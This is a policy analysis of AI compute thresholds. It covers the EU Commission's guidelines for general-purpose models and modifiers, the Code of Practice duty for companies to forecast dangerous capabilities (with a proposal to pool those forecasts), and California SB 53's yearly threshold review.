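6 × 10^9 × D = 10^23, or D ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

A one-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, more than the 15.6 trillion Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. At a threshold of 10^22, it would have needed only 1.7 trillion. Much of the relief for small developers therefore comes from how the Commission interpreted two words in a recital.

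The Commission added speech because a model that can use language in any form can communicate, store knowledge and reason. It also replaced the presumption with an "indicative criterion", which allows exceptions both for models that meet it and for models that do not. The rules do not cover a chess program or a weather model, even if its training took 10^24 operations.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

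The July version of the one-third rule compares the compute used for a modification with the compute used for the original training run. The Commission's reason is that training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a model with more parameters. A fixed threshold would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

The formula makes this clearer. Suppose the original developer trained N parameters on D tokens, and another firm then trains all of them on D′ more. The firm exceeds a third of the original compute when

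6 × N × D′ > (6 × N × D) / 3, or D′ > D/3

The number of parameters cancels out. A firm would have to train Llama 3.1 405B on more than 5.2 trillion additional tokens to become the provider of the modified model.

The change greatly raised the limit for most modifiers. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. Under the April proposal, a firm modifying it would have taken on a provider's basic duties if the modification used about 3.3 × 10^21 operations. The July guidelines set that limit at 1.1 × 10^24, over 300 times as high.

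The relative rule produces odd results for large models. A firm could use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify Llama 3.1 405B and remain below the limit of about 1.3 × 10^25. If it used the same compute to train a new model, that model would fall under the Act's presumption of systemic risk.

A modifier that doesn't know the original model's compute, and cannot estimate it, has to use a third of the legal threshold instead. This is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For a model above its legal threshold, this limit is always lower than a third of the model's actual compute, so a modifier can use less compute before reaching the limit if the original developer keeps the figure secret.

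The Commission's July rules on modifiers also dropped a safeguard that the AI Office had proposed in April. Under the proposal, a firm that modified an ordinary general-purpose model would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if its own compute and the original model's together exceeded 10^25 operations. Otherwise, nobody would have assessed the systemic risk of the combined model. Under the July rules, a firm that added 2 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 would not normally count as the provider, because it used only 22% of the original compute, even though the total exceeds 10^25. The guidelines give no reason for the omission.

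The Commission relaxed the rule for original providers. In April, a company's modification of its own model could create a distinct model if it used more than a third of the relevant compute threshold. Now, as Orrick explains, everything the company does after the large pre-training run belongs to the same model's life cycle. The Commission reasons that techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

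Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) suggests that a provider arguably keeps this extra time even if it later modifies the model. Only a new large pre-training run would clearly end the extra time.

### Which operations count

In April the AI Office proposed counting activities that were part of training or fed directly into it, and leaving out anything before the large pre-training run. The July guidelines adopted a broader principle, that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. One exception is compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public data. The Commission said it widened the margin of error because compute is hard to estimate precisely, especially before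 training is complete.

The wider principle applies only to the systemic-risk category. For ordinary general-purpose models, the European Commission counts only the operations that contribute directly to updating the parameters. It isn't clear whether this includes the generation step in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts and then trains on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If generation doesn't count, the total falls by a quarter, and by more if the developer discards many attempts.

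In April, N in the 6 × N × D formula was the number of parameters active for each token, so the formula also worked for mixture-of-experts models. In July, the Commission made the formula less useful by changing N to the total number of parameters and restricting the formula to some dense models, which meant that developers of mixture-of-experts models could no longer use it. The Commission also kept the April document's mistaken test for what counts as a "large" model, which compares the length of the input with the number of parameters.

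### Looking for the effect of the responses

The Commission has made it difficult to establish who influenced the guidelines. Its page on the guidelines has the text in all 24 official languages and the decision approving it, but not the consultation responses or a summary of them. Readers have to find the submissions that respondents chose to publish. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and develops its own, lists its submission in *Policy docs*.

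The guidelines state that they take into account the consultation and advice from experts, including the Joint Research Centre's pool. The Commission also presented an earlier version to national governments through the AI Board on 30 June. The Commission doesn't attribute any change to any of these sources. The pool's studies came out in October, three months after the guidelines.

Some changes resemble points in the published responses. FIZ Karlsruhe had asked whether developers who scrape the web would have to count the compute used to generate any machine-written text they collected, and the July guidelines exempt that compute when the synthetic data is publicly accessible. The response may not have prompted the exemption, since the AI Office had already asked about synthetic data from third parties in the consultation.

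The April document had already distinguished between modifiers that could and could not be expected to know the original model's compute, so the July version's special rule for those that don't know it may not be a response to AFME. The Commission also had more need for such a rule once it made the main limit relative to the original model's compute. Under the April proposal, at least for the one-third test, a bank would have needed to know only its own compute and whether the original model was in the systemic-risk category. Under the July version, it depends more on information that AFME said developers withhold.

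The footnote on 10^23 is the strongest evidence that the Commission changed its mind. In it, the Commission acknowledges that it raised the proposed value tenfold and explains what was wrong with the examples behind the old one. But nothing links the correction to a particular response. AFME had accepted the old figure, and FIZ Karlsruhe had objected to the use of compute itself without asking for a tenfold increase.

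Other objections received no visible reply. FIZ Karlsruhe pointed out that the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and asked how providers could then be required to notify before training. Under the July guidelines, providers are still expected to notify at that stage, and the required estimate is widened from pre-training compute to the cumulative total. The guidelines don't address the objection. An American agency that ignored such an objection in a final rule would have risked losing in court.

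### The assumption that few modifications were large

The AI Office also based its April proposal on the assumption that no downstream modification had yet significantly changed systemic risk, and that "few or no modifications" had used a third of 10^25 operations. It gave no list or count to support this. In the questions that FIZ Karlsruhe reprinted, the AI Office did not ask for examples above that amount, but it did ask for examples of smaller modifications that had unforeseeably changed a model's systemic risk. FIZ Karlsruhe suggested fine-tuning for disinformation, without naming a model.

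Cost would not have ruled out larger modifications. A third of 10^25 FLOP, about the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, would cost only about $2.3 million to rent by Heim and Koessler's optimistic 2024 estimate. The assumption was therefore mostly about what firms chose to do.

In April the AI Office wrote that pre-training still accounted for "the vast majority" of the compute behind the most advanced models. But xAI said that the reinforcement learning for Grok 4, released that July, used compute on the scale of pre-training. The guidelines published the same month omit the AI Office's claim. Grok 4 makes it plausible that a downstream modification could use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Grok 4 was not itself such a modification, because xAI was training its own model, and under the guidelines no amount of reinforcement learning by the original provider creates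 a new model.

A proper test would need compute figures from firms that modify other companies' models. These rules don't require firms below the limit to report their figures, so outsiders can't easily tell how close modifiers come to it.

A modification can greatly change a model's abilities while using far less than a third of the original training compute, the limit set in the guidelines. DeepSeek made a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 strong at competition mathematics by fine-tuning it on about 800,000 examples of R1's output. Alibaba had used some 18 trillion tokens, so each of DeepSeek's examples would have had to be 7.5 million tokens long to reach a third of that in one pass. The guidelines treat the one-third limit only as an indication of a significant change, so the Commission could still classify a firm in DeepSeek's position as a provider. The Commission would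 then have to show how the modification had changed the model's abilities, using the kind of tests that the AI Office had considered too immature.

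## Company forecasts of dangerous capabilities under the EU Code of Practice

A developer can forecast its own progress with information that outsiders lack, such as test results from unreleased models and plans for the next training run. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* requires companies that sign it to put such forecasts in writing. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting as independent experts, and the Commission published the chapter on 10 July 2025.

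### What companies have to forecast

Under the Code, each signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risks, in which it divides the main risks into tiers defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the one the model has reached. The research group METR published a sample framework, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), that covers four such risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

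For each risk that has tiers, Measure 1.1 requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. For example, if its best model is in the first of three tiers for cyber offence, the company estimates when it will have a model beyond that tier. The model counts even if the company never releases it. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

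The framework also describes the safeguards the company would need at each tier, so the forecast gives a rough deadline for having them ready. If a company can foresee that its risks will soon become unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to act before going further. This gives companies a reason to predict later dates, because an early date means doing expensive work sooner and the Code sets no specific penalty for a date that proves too late.

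Measure 3.1 concerns the evidence that companies gather when they analyse a risk. Its examples include forecasts of algorithmic efficiency, compute use, data availability and energy use. The first two also determine how quickly a compute threshold becomes outdated. Forecasting is one of eight suggested methods, and a company may use others instead, such as literature reviews or expert interviews. The Code doesn't explicitly require the dates under Measure 1.1 to rest on the same assumptions as any forecasts under Measure 3.1. A company could therefore assume rapid efficiency gains in one document and slow gains in the other, and only a reader with both would notice.

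Companies must also make their best efforts to collect information for these estimates from models already on the market. They could supplement this information with a public trend such as METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks that models can complete.

### What the AI Office and the public can see

The AI Office receives much more than the public does.

| Material | AI Office | Public |
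|---|---|---|
| Framework, including the forecasts | Unredacted, within five business days of the company confirming it | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |
| Report on each model | Normally by the model's release, with redactions only for national security law | A summary on the same condition, with high-level risk results and safeguards |
| Detailed evaluation records and key decisions | On request | No duty to publish |

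Companies can remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries, and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A forecast of the next advance in capability could easily count as commercially sensitive, since it suggests when the company will have a better model. The Code lists some of what a summary of a model report must contain, but has no such list for framework summaries. A company could probably leave out both the forecast date and the reasons for it.

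Model reports can also contain evidence about the compute threshold. The Code's examples of what to report include designs that materially improve computational efficiency and scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models. Companies must also describe in general terms how they intend to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office could use this information to judge whether 10^25 operations is still a sensible threshold, but its duty of confidentiality would limit how much of the evidence it could publish. Under the Code, information about future business activities will be "understood as subject to change", which is reasonable for a business plan but gives a company an easy excuse for a poor forecast.

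Companies' public frameworks don't show conclusively whether the companies have made the forecasts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares eight companies and lists frameworks for five of them. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, before the Code was final. xAI's dates from August and Google DeepMind's from September. Meta's dates from July, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta declined to sign the Code. Even when a framework is recent enough to reflect the Code, the company may give the AI Office a fuller version. If the public version contains no forecast dates, an outsider can't tell whether the company removed them or never produced them.

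METR's sample framework includes estimates of when a company may reach higher tiers. Outsiders can use it to see what an answer to Measure 1.1 might look like, but it doesn't include any company's actual forecast.

### Influence on the drafting

The experts drafted the Code over nine months, with feedback from companies, civil society and other experts. The first draft acknowledged that its list of systemic risks would change over time. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, asked in its December 2024 feedback how the AI Office would keep the list current. It recommended a "risk-forecasting methodology" for updating the list as political, economic, social and environmental conditions changed.

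Measure 1.1 does not seem to have resulted from this request, which addressed a different question. ALLAI wanted a way to decide which risks belonged on the list, while Measure 1.1 concerns when a company's models will reach a higher tier of a risk already on it. The first draft had already named forecasting as a method for studying models, in a passage that ALLAI quoted, so ALLAI didn't introduce the idea, though it may have strengthened the case for it.

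ALLAI's other requests had mixed results. It objected to a separate category of "substantial" systemic risk because it considered systemic risks substantial by definition, and the final commitments don't use the term. It also wanted equally strict rules for small companies, but the final chapter allows them simpler ways to comply. It asked for channels through which the public could report risks, and the final text lists these as one possible method of monitoring. Companies must also tell users and other third parties about any channels for reporting serious incidents directly.

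The influence of feedback is hard to trace through successive drafts. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that feedback included at that stage might not remain in the final version, and that unchanged passages might simply not have been reviewed yet. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that the last round would use feedback from a survey and from workshops for providers. It gave working-group participants and plenary observers until 30 March 2025 to comment in writing. Outsiders thus had several chances to affect the text, but the drafters, unlike American agencies, had no duty to answer significant comments.

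The drafters wanted the Code to remain open to challenge. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with input from independent experts and other interested groups. Such a review could tighten the forecasting duty or require companies to publish more of their results.

### The proposal to pool forecasts

Companies that have signed the Code discuss its application with the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*, lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the taskforce's members and dates its first meeting to the end of January. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well experts and skilled amateurs predict events, presented at the meeting on 27 March 2026. Participants discussed the idea of companies submitting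 forecasts twice a year, which would then be pooled and anonymised, but left the practical questions open.

Measure 1.1 allows a company's estimates to take into account aggregate forecasts and other estimates that it produces with other providers. The company would still have to justify its own dates, so a pooled figure couldn't replace its individual forecast.

The AI Office already has a right to see each signatory's forecast, so it would learn less about any one company from an anonymous pool than from the frameworks. Pooling would be useful because companies would all answer the same question and update their answers regularly. The Code otherwise requires a full review of a framework only every 12 months, unless the company has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. Companies might also agree to publish a pooled figure even if they would refuse to publish their own.

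Agreeing on the question would be difficult because companies define their own tiers. OpenAI's framework has High and Critical levels, Google DeepMind's has Critical Capability Levels, and the definitions differ. Each company also forecasts the next tier above its own best model, so a leading developer and one well behind it could both answer "one year" and mean very different abilities. A useful pool of forecasts would need a common description of the ability, or a score on a named test, and someone to decide when a model had reached it. It would also miss companies outside the Code, such as Meta, unless they volunteered.

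Publishing the result could also do harm, because companies might rush to reach a dangerous capability first if they learned that their rivals were about to reach it. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a related problem that the Taskforce discussed in July 2026. Some frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses, which may let a company advance its models because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office told companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

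There is no public sign that the AI Office has adopted or rejected the pooling idea. CADE's summary of the July meeting doesn't mention it, and neither does Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), an account of the AI Office's report on that meeting. The Office explained how companies could assess risks after release using data from real-world use. The same monitoring should inform the forecasts, but neither account mentions this.

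The forecasts don't appear to have had guidance comparable to that for other parts of the Code. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses who at a company should be responsible for systemic risk and includes a detailed checklist.

The AI Office can still question a company's forecast in private. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. It also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers. An employee who thought a forecast was dishonest could therefore give the office evidence that an outsider without access to the forecast would not have.

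### An invented example

Suppose five companies agree on a definition of a dangerous cyber ability and forecast how many months it will take them to build a model that has it. All the figures and reasons below are invented.

| Company | Forecast in months | Main reason | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | A large training run is under way | 7 |
| B | 9 | Test scores are rising steadily | 12 |
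| C | 12 | Efficiency gains will slow down | 5 |
| D | 15 | A new data centre opens next year | 16 |
| E | 36 | Chips are scarce | 30 |

Company C forecast that it would reach the ability in 12 months, but it did so in five. If it had planned its safeguards around its forecast, it would have had a dangerous model without them for seven months. This error doesn't show in the pooled figures, where the forecast looks perfect because the median forecast and the median outcome are both 12 months. Comparing its own forecast with the median would also have given company C false reassurance, since the two were identical.

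The median also hides the spread. Forecasts of 11, 12, 12, 13 and 14 months would have the same median, even though no company would then expect to reach the ability within four months. If company A cut its forecast from four months to one, the median would not change. This resistance to extreme values is useful when one company guesses carelessly, but it is a drawback when the extreme value comes from the company with the most advanced model.

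Critics would struggle to challenge an anonymous forecast of "12 months" published without reasons. C's forecast depends on efficiency gains slowing down, which outside researchers could test against public data if they knew about it. Publishing the range of forecasts and an unattributed list of reasons would help, but with only five companies, readers might guess which one gave the earliest date.

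A regulator may also care more about when the first company reaches an ability than about the median. Suppose each of the five has a 20% chance of reaching it within six months. The median probability is 20%, but if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one company gets there is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

In practice the chances would not be independent, because companies use similar methods and learn from each other. That would probably put the figure below 67%, though it could not fall below 20%. Whoever runs the pool would have to ask about the first company directly, or keep enough information about the individual forecasts to estimate the answer.

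### Why forecasts need scoring

Pooling forecasts reduces errors that point in different directions, but it can't remove an error that most forecasters share. In 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. A median of company forecasts could have the same problem, which would go unnoticed unless someone compared the forecasts with the outcomes.

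Companies might forecast better than the Institute's experts because they can see their own unreleased models. But they also have a stronger motive to skew their forecasts, since predicting an early date creates work and may alarm regulators. The Institute's finding doesn't show which effect is larger, because it covers only experts' predictions of progress in general.

Scoring a forecast requires the company to state a probability. Measure 1.1 allows ranges such as "one to three years", but these are hard to score unless the company says how likely the outcome is to fall inside them. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If a model passes a tier by a certain date, a company that gave this a 20% chance scores 0.64 and one that gave it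 60% scores 0.16. One poor score proves little, because events with a 20% chance should still happen a fifth of the time. The AI Office would therefore need a series of forecasts, and a record would build up faster from questions about test scores six months ahead than from questions about tiers that a company may take years to reach.

Someone other than the company should also decide whether the event has happened. The Code gives some independent evaluators free access to a company's most capable released models, and normally prevents the company from delaying publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators could show that a released model had reached a tier earlier than forecast. But the company may have reached that tier months before with a model it used only internally, which the evaluators have no general right to test.

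The Code already provides most of what the AI Office would need to score forecasts. Companies must date each version of their framework and explain what changed, so the Office can see whether a forecast changed and why. It could score each company's forecasts privately and publish the results without the forecast dates, and the scientific panel could advise it on the method. Scoring would require staff who follow the technology closely, and the experts who drafted the Code asked the AI Office to set up a technical foresight unit for that kind of work.

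## California's yearly review of its frontier model definition

California's frontier AI law requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the threshold of 10^26 operations every year and send recommendations to the Legislature, starting by 1 January 2027. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets no date for reviewing its threshold. California's legislators chose yearly recommendations after a veto, an expert report and two proposals that would have let officials change the threshold themselves.

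### The call for a trajectory analysis

Senate Bill 1047 used a combined test of compute and cost. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed it by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

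Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He questioned whether compute and cost were the right test and warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered. He would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Taken literally, this was a request for measurements of how AI had developed and a forecast of where it was going.

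Newsom gave the task to a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* notes that Li had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047. The governor's announcement of the final report, reposted in EIN Presswire's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, still described the aim as a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models.

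*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out on 17 June 2025. According to TIME, it found that AI capabilities had advanced rapidly since the veto, and it cited a test on which OpenAI's o3 reportedly outperformed 94% of virologists. Newsom had asked where AI was heading, but the report's conclusions on thresholds, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, contain no growth rate or projection. It cites the EU's 10^25 threshold and the other criteria in Annex XIII as an example of flexibility, and advises policymakers to make sure they can both update the numbers and "change the metrics altogether".

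### What the comments asked for

The working group's draft, published on 18 March 2025, received over one hundred public comments, according to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. Industry commenters wanted clear standards and warned against discouraging open-source development. In its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, the AI Alliance asked for a fuller treatment of open models, which it thought could help with wider governance problems.

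The most detailed comments on thresholds came from Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which the Institute for Law & AI published as the authors' own views. They supported compute thresholds but expected any fixed one to become inaccurate. It could keep covering large models that had proved harmless while missing small ones that better methods had made dangerous. They wanted the working group's report to state plainly that a law without a way to update its threshold would probably fail.

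Arnold and Bernardo also explained why legislators resist updating. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will stretch the law far beyond its purpose, and agencies may lack the expertise. Arnold and Bernardo's remedies included reviews at predictable intervals, a list of criteria, and a purpose clause to limit what an updater could do. The clause could, for example, restrict updates to the most advanced models in at least one field, or to models that substantially increase a named risk.

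The draft gave three considerations for designing a threshold: how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how easily someone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can verify it. Arnold and Bernardo proposed four more:

- how closely the quantity tracks risk
- how hard it is to evade
- how clearly a company can predict that the rule will apply to it
- how well the threshold will stay accurate over time.

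The final report's conclusions on thresholds still name only the original three. They stress updating, as Arnold and Bernardo had asked, but the March draft already did. BCLP's *From Veto to Victory* quotes the draft as calling for thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated". According to the governor's announcement, the final report incorporates public feedback, but the announcement doesn't identify any resulting change. The comments may have strengthened the passage on updating, but there is no good evidence that they produced it.

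### How SB 53 got its numbers

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced Senate Bill 53 in 2025. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), it was still a whistleblower bill when the Senate passed it on 28 May. By July, after the working group's report, it had become a transparency bill for developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 took that threshold from SB 1047, which had taken it from the 2023 executive order.

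The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue test of $100 million a year at its hearing on 16 July, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Amendments of 5 September raised the threshold to $500 million. The committee's September analysis lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", but this does not explain the choice of $500 million. The amendments went into print only days before the hearing on 11 September, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

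Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its definitions create two groups of companies:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
- A *large frontier developer* also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments, including those for models it uses only internally.

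A company's revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous its models are. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, renting the chips for a 10^26-operation training run would cost about $70 million, so a start-up with rich investors and almost no customers could afford one and still escape the heavier duties. The revenue test identifies which companies can afford the paperwork, which is a reasonable basis for dividing the burden of a transparency law.

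Another September amendment, which received less attention but may matter more, excluded models below the compute threshold. Under the July version, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations had duties for all its foundation models, though it could explain why it left some out of its safety protocol. If GPT-5 took less than 10^26 operations, as Epoch AI speculatively estimates, the final law would not have required a transparency report from OpenAI for a model like it, however capable it was. The change makes the law less responsive to the concern about smaller models in Newsom's veto message.

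California also has no process for exempting harmless models that exceed its compute threshold, though Arnold and Bernardo had recommended exemption processes for such cases. The EU lets a provider argue that its model is harmless despite its compute, but in California a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model whatever it can do. Only the Legislature can remove that label, by changing the definition.

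In *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, Crowell & Moring expected the law to cover few models at first but many more within a few years. The firm cited a forecast that matches Epoch AI's median scenario. Public compute figures are now so scarce that the Department will have to do its first review without a reliable count of the models the law covers.

### Who may change the number

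California considered three ways of updating the threshold, and each gave officials less power than the one before.

| Proposal | Who would update the definition | How |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Government Operations Agency, with a new Board of Frontier Models | Yearly regulations |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Attorney General | Yearly regulations, within limits |
| SB 53 as enacted | Legislature, on the advice of the Department of Technology | A new statute |

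Accounts differ on how the first proposal, SB 1047, could be updated. Arnold and Bernardo wrote that the final bill had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation. Ilan, Dunning and colleagues (2025), in *California Enacts Landmark AI Safety Law But With Very Narrow Applicability*, wrote that it gave the Attorney General the power to make updates. But according to the bill's digest, which LegiPlex reproduces, the Government Operations Agency would issue regulations yearly, and the committee's summary is broadly consistent with this.

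The July version of SB 53 included a safeguard much like the purpose clause that Arnold and Bernardo had proposed. The Attorney General could redefine a "large developer", but the new definition could cover only well-resourced companies at the frontier. If smaller or less advanced developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. The safeguard addressed the fear of overreach well, but the September amendments removed it along with the Attorney General's power to change the definition.

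There are still fair arguments for leaving the decision with legislators. The definition determines which companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect them. Under the July version, the Attorney General would also have decided which companies the law covered. Elected legislators are also better placed to decide whether a threshold should follow the largest models or a fixed level of danger, because that is a choice about the law's purpose.

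The cost is time. If the Department recommends a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and the Legislature passes an ordinary bill that year, the change will normally take effect on 1 January 2028. At the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports, the largest training run would be five times as large by then. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 16 months, which is slower than any of the estimates Epoch AI cites. Even at that rate, the compute needed to match a 10^26 model from September 2025, when Newsom signed the law, would have fallen over 27 months to

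10^26 / 2^(27/16) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25

The Legislature can move faster by passing an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately if two-thirds of each house support it. Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. But the Legislature can also ignore the recommendation, and the Reason Foundation doubts whether the Department can persuade it.

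Outsiders also lost procedural rights when the regulation became a recommendation. California's Administrative Procedure Act normally gives the public at least 45 days to comment on a proposed regulation and requires the agency to respond in writing to each objection. Neither requirement applies to a report to the Legislature. A critic of the 10^26 figure would probably have been entitled to a reasoned answer from the Attorney General, but the Department of Technology only has to take the comment into account.

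### What the Department must consider

The California Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Under the statute, the frontier model definition should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which favours raising the compute threshold as the largest models use more compute. But the committee's analysis explains the review partly by noting that a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less compute in future, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The European Commission faces the same conflict over its own threshold.

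Five factors guide the recommendations.

The Department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and in international standards for managing catastrophic risk. It must align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the California law's purposes, but the statute doesn't require it to match the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. There is little federal law to follow, since the executive order has been revoked and the limit on exporting model weights serves a different purpose.

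The statute lists academics, industry, the open-source community and governmental entities as sources of stakeholder input. It doesn't name civil society groups, but the list is not exhaustive.

**Early determination.** A company should be able to tell before it trains or deploys a model whether the law will cover it. Compute and the previous year's revenue meet this criterion well, but a capability test meets it poorly.

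A single numerical threshold is simple to apply, at least when one company does all the training. The calculation is harder when several companies train a model in turn.

People other than the developer should be able to check whether the definition applies. Listed companies publish their revenue, but outsiders can rarely verify a count of operations without the developer's records.

The last three factors closely follow the considerations in the working group's draft and were already in the July version of the bill. Clarity is the only one of the four factors proposed by Arnold and Bernardo that has a rough equivalent in the list. No factor covers how well the threshold tracks risk or how easily a company could evade it, though the Department can still examine both because it must assess recent evidence and scientific literature. The committee expected that the Department might recommend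 criteria based on capability, but these would do poorly on early determination and probably on simplicity, so the list favours keeping some kind of compute threshold.

### A company that fine-tunes an open model

The definitions are hardest to apply when a company further trains an open-weight model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, uses the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models. Under the statute, a model's compute includes its original training run and any later fine-tuning. Curl argues that if Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, the combined total might make the company a frontier developer, even though it does nothing to advance AI.

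Curl doesn't discuss a clause that seems to prevent Airbnb from becoming a frontier developer by fine-tuning a model. The clause defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, at least the threshold amount of compute to do so. On the natural reading, the company itself must use more than 10^26 operations, so the fine-tuned model could be a frontier model without making Airbnb a frontier developer.

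That reading protects Airbnb but leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains an open model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations makes the result a frontier model, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report for the model or report its safety incidents.

The opposite reading counts the original training run toward the fine-tuner's total, which closes the gap but would cover many companies that do very little training. If an open model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, a company that fine-tuned it with 1% of that amount would spend about $1.4 million on compute at Heim and Koessler's prices. If the company's revenue were above $500 million, it would have to produce the same safety framework and risk summaries as OpenAI. Companies would therefore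 have a strong reason to avoid the most capable open models, as industry commenters warned in 2025.

As a compromise, Curl proposes that the Department count the combined compute but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, such as Google and Microsoft. The Department can only recommend changes to the definition, although Curl writes as though it could make them itself. Another option is to follow the EU's rule for modifiers. The four options compare as follows on the Department's practical factors.

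| Compute that counts | Can the company tell in advance? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own | Yes | Yes | Only with the company's records |
| The company's plus the original run | Only if it knows the original figure | Fairly | Only with both developers' figures |
| The same total, for AI businesses only | As above, and only if "substantial" is clear | No | As above, plus a judgement about the business |
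| The company's own, if above a third of the original run (EU) | Yes, with a fallback limit if the original is unknown | Fairly | Only with both developers' figures |

Counting only the company's own compute does best on these factors, even though it creates the gap. Among the alternatives, the EU's rule has the advantage of depending on how much the company changed the model, not on what kind of business it runs. In the example above, 3 × 10^25 is more than a third of 8 × 10^25, so the second company would be responsible for the combined model, while the company that added 1% would not. The Department could recommend a similar rule, though it would still miss a small amount of fine-tuning that greatly increased a model's abilities.

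The problem is not yet urgent for a company in Airbnb's position. Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's training compute, but outsiders can estimate it for some versions. The largest open Qwen2.5 model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7.8 × 10^24 operations. A company building on it would have to add more than 9 × 10^25 operations to reach the 10^26 threshold. The definition will matter more once companies routinely build on open models near or above the threshold.

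Curl raises the same question about distillation and suggests that the Department may need to count the larger model's compute. Outsiders would have trouble checking how such a rule applies to a given model, as they would with the distillation clause in New York's 2025 bill.

### The web form of 2026

The California Department of Technology collected input for its first review through a web form, which covered each of the three definitions and had space for other comments. Anyone could respond, including people with no affiliation, and the Department planned information sessions on how to respond. It would review only responses submitted through the form before 1 June 2026.

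The page with the form reproduced the definitions and the five factors but gave no draft recommendation, data or forecast for people to criticise. Respondents had to guess which options the Department was considering. By contrast, when the AI Office in Brussels consulted on general-purpose models, it had proposed a number and shown the four models that number was based on.

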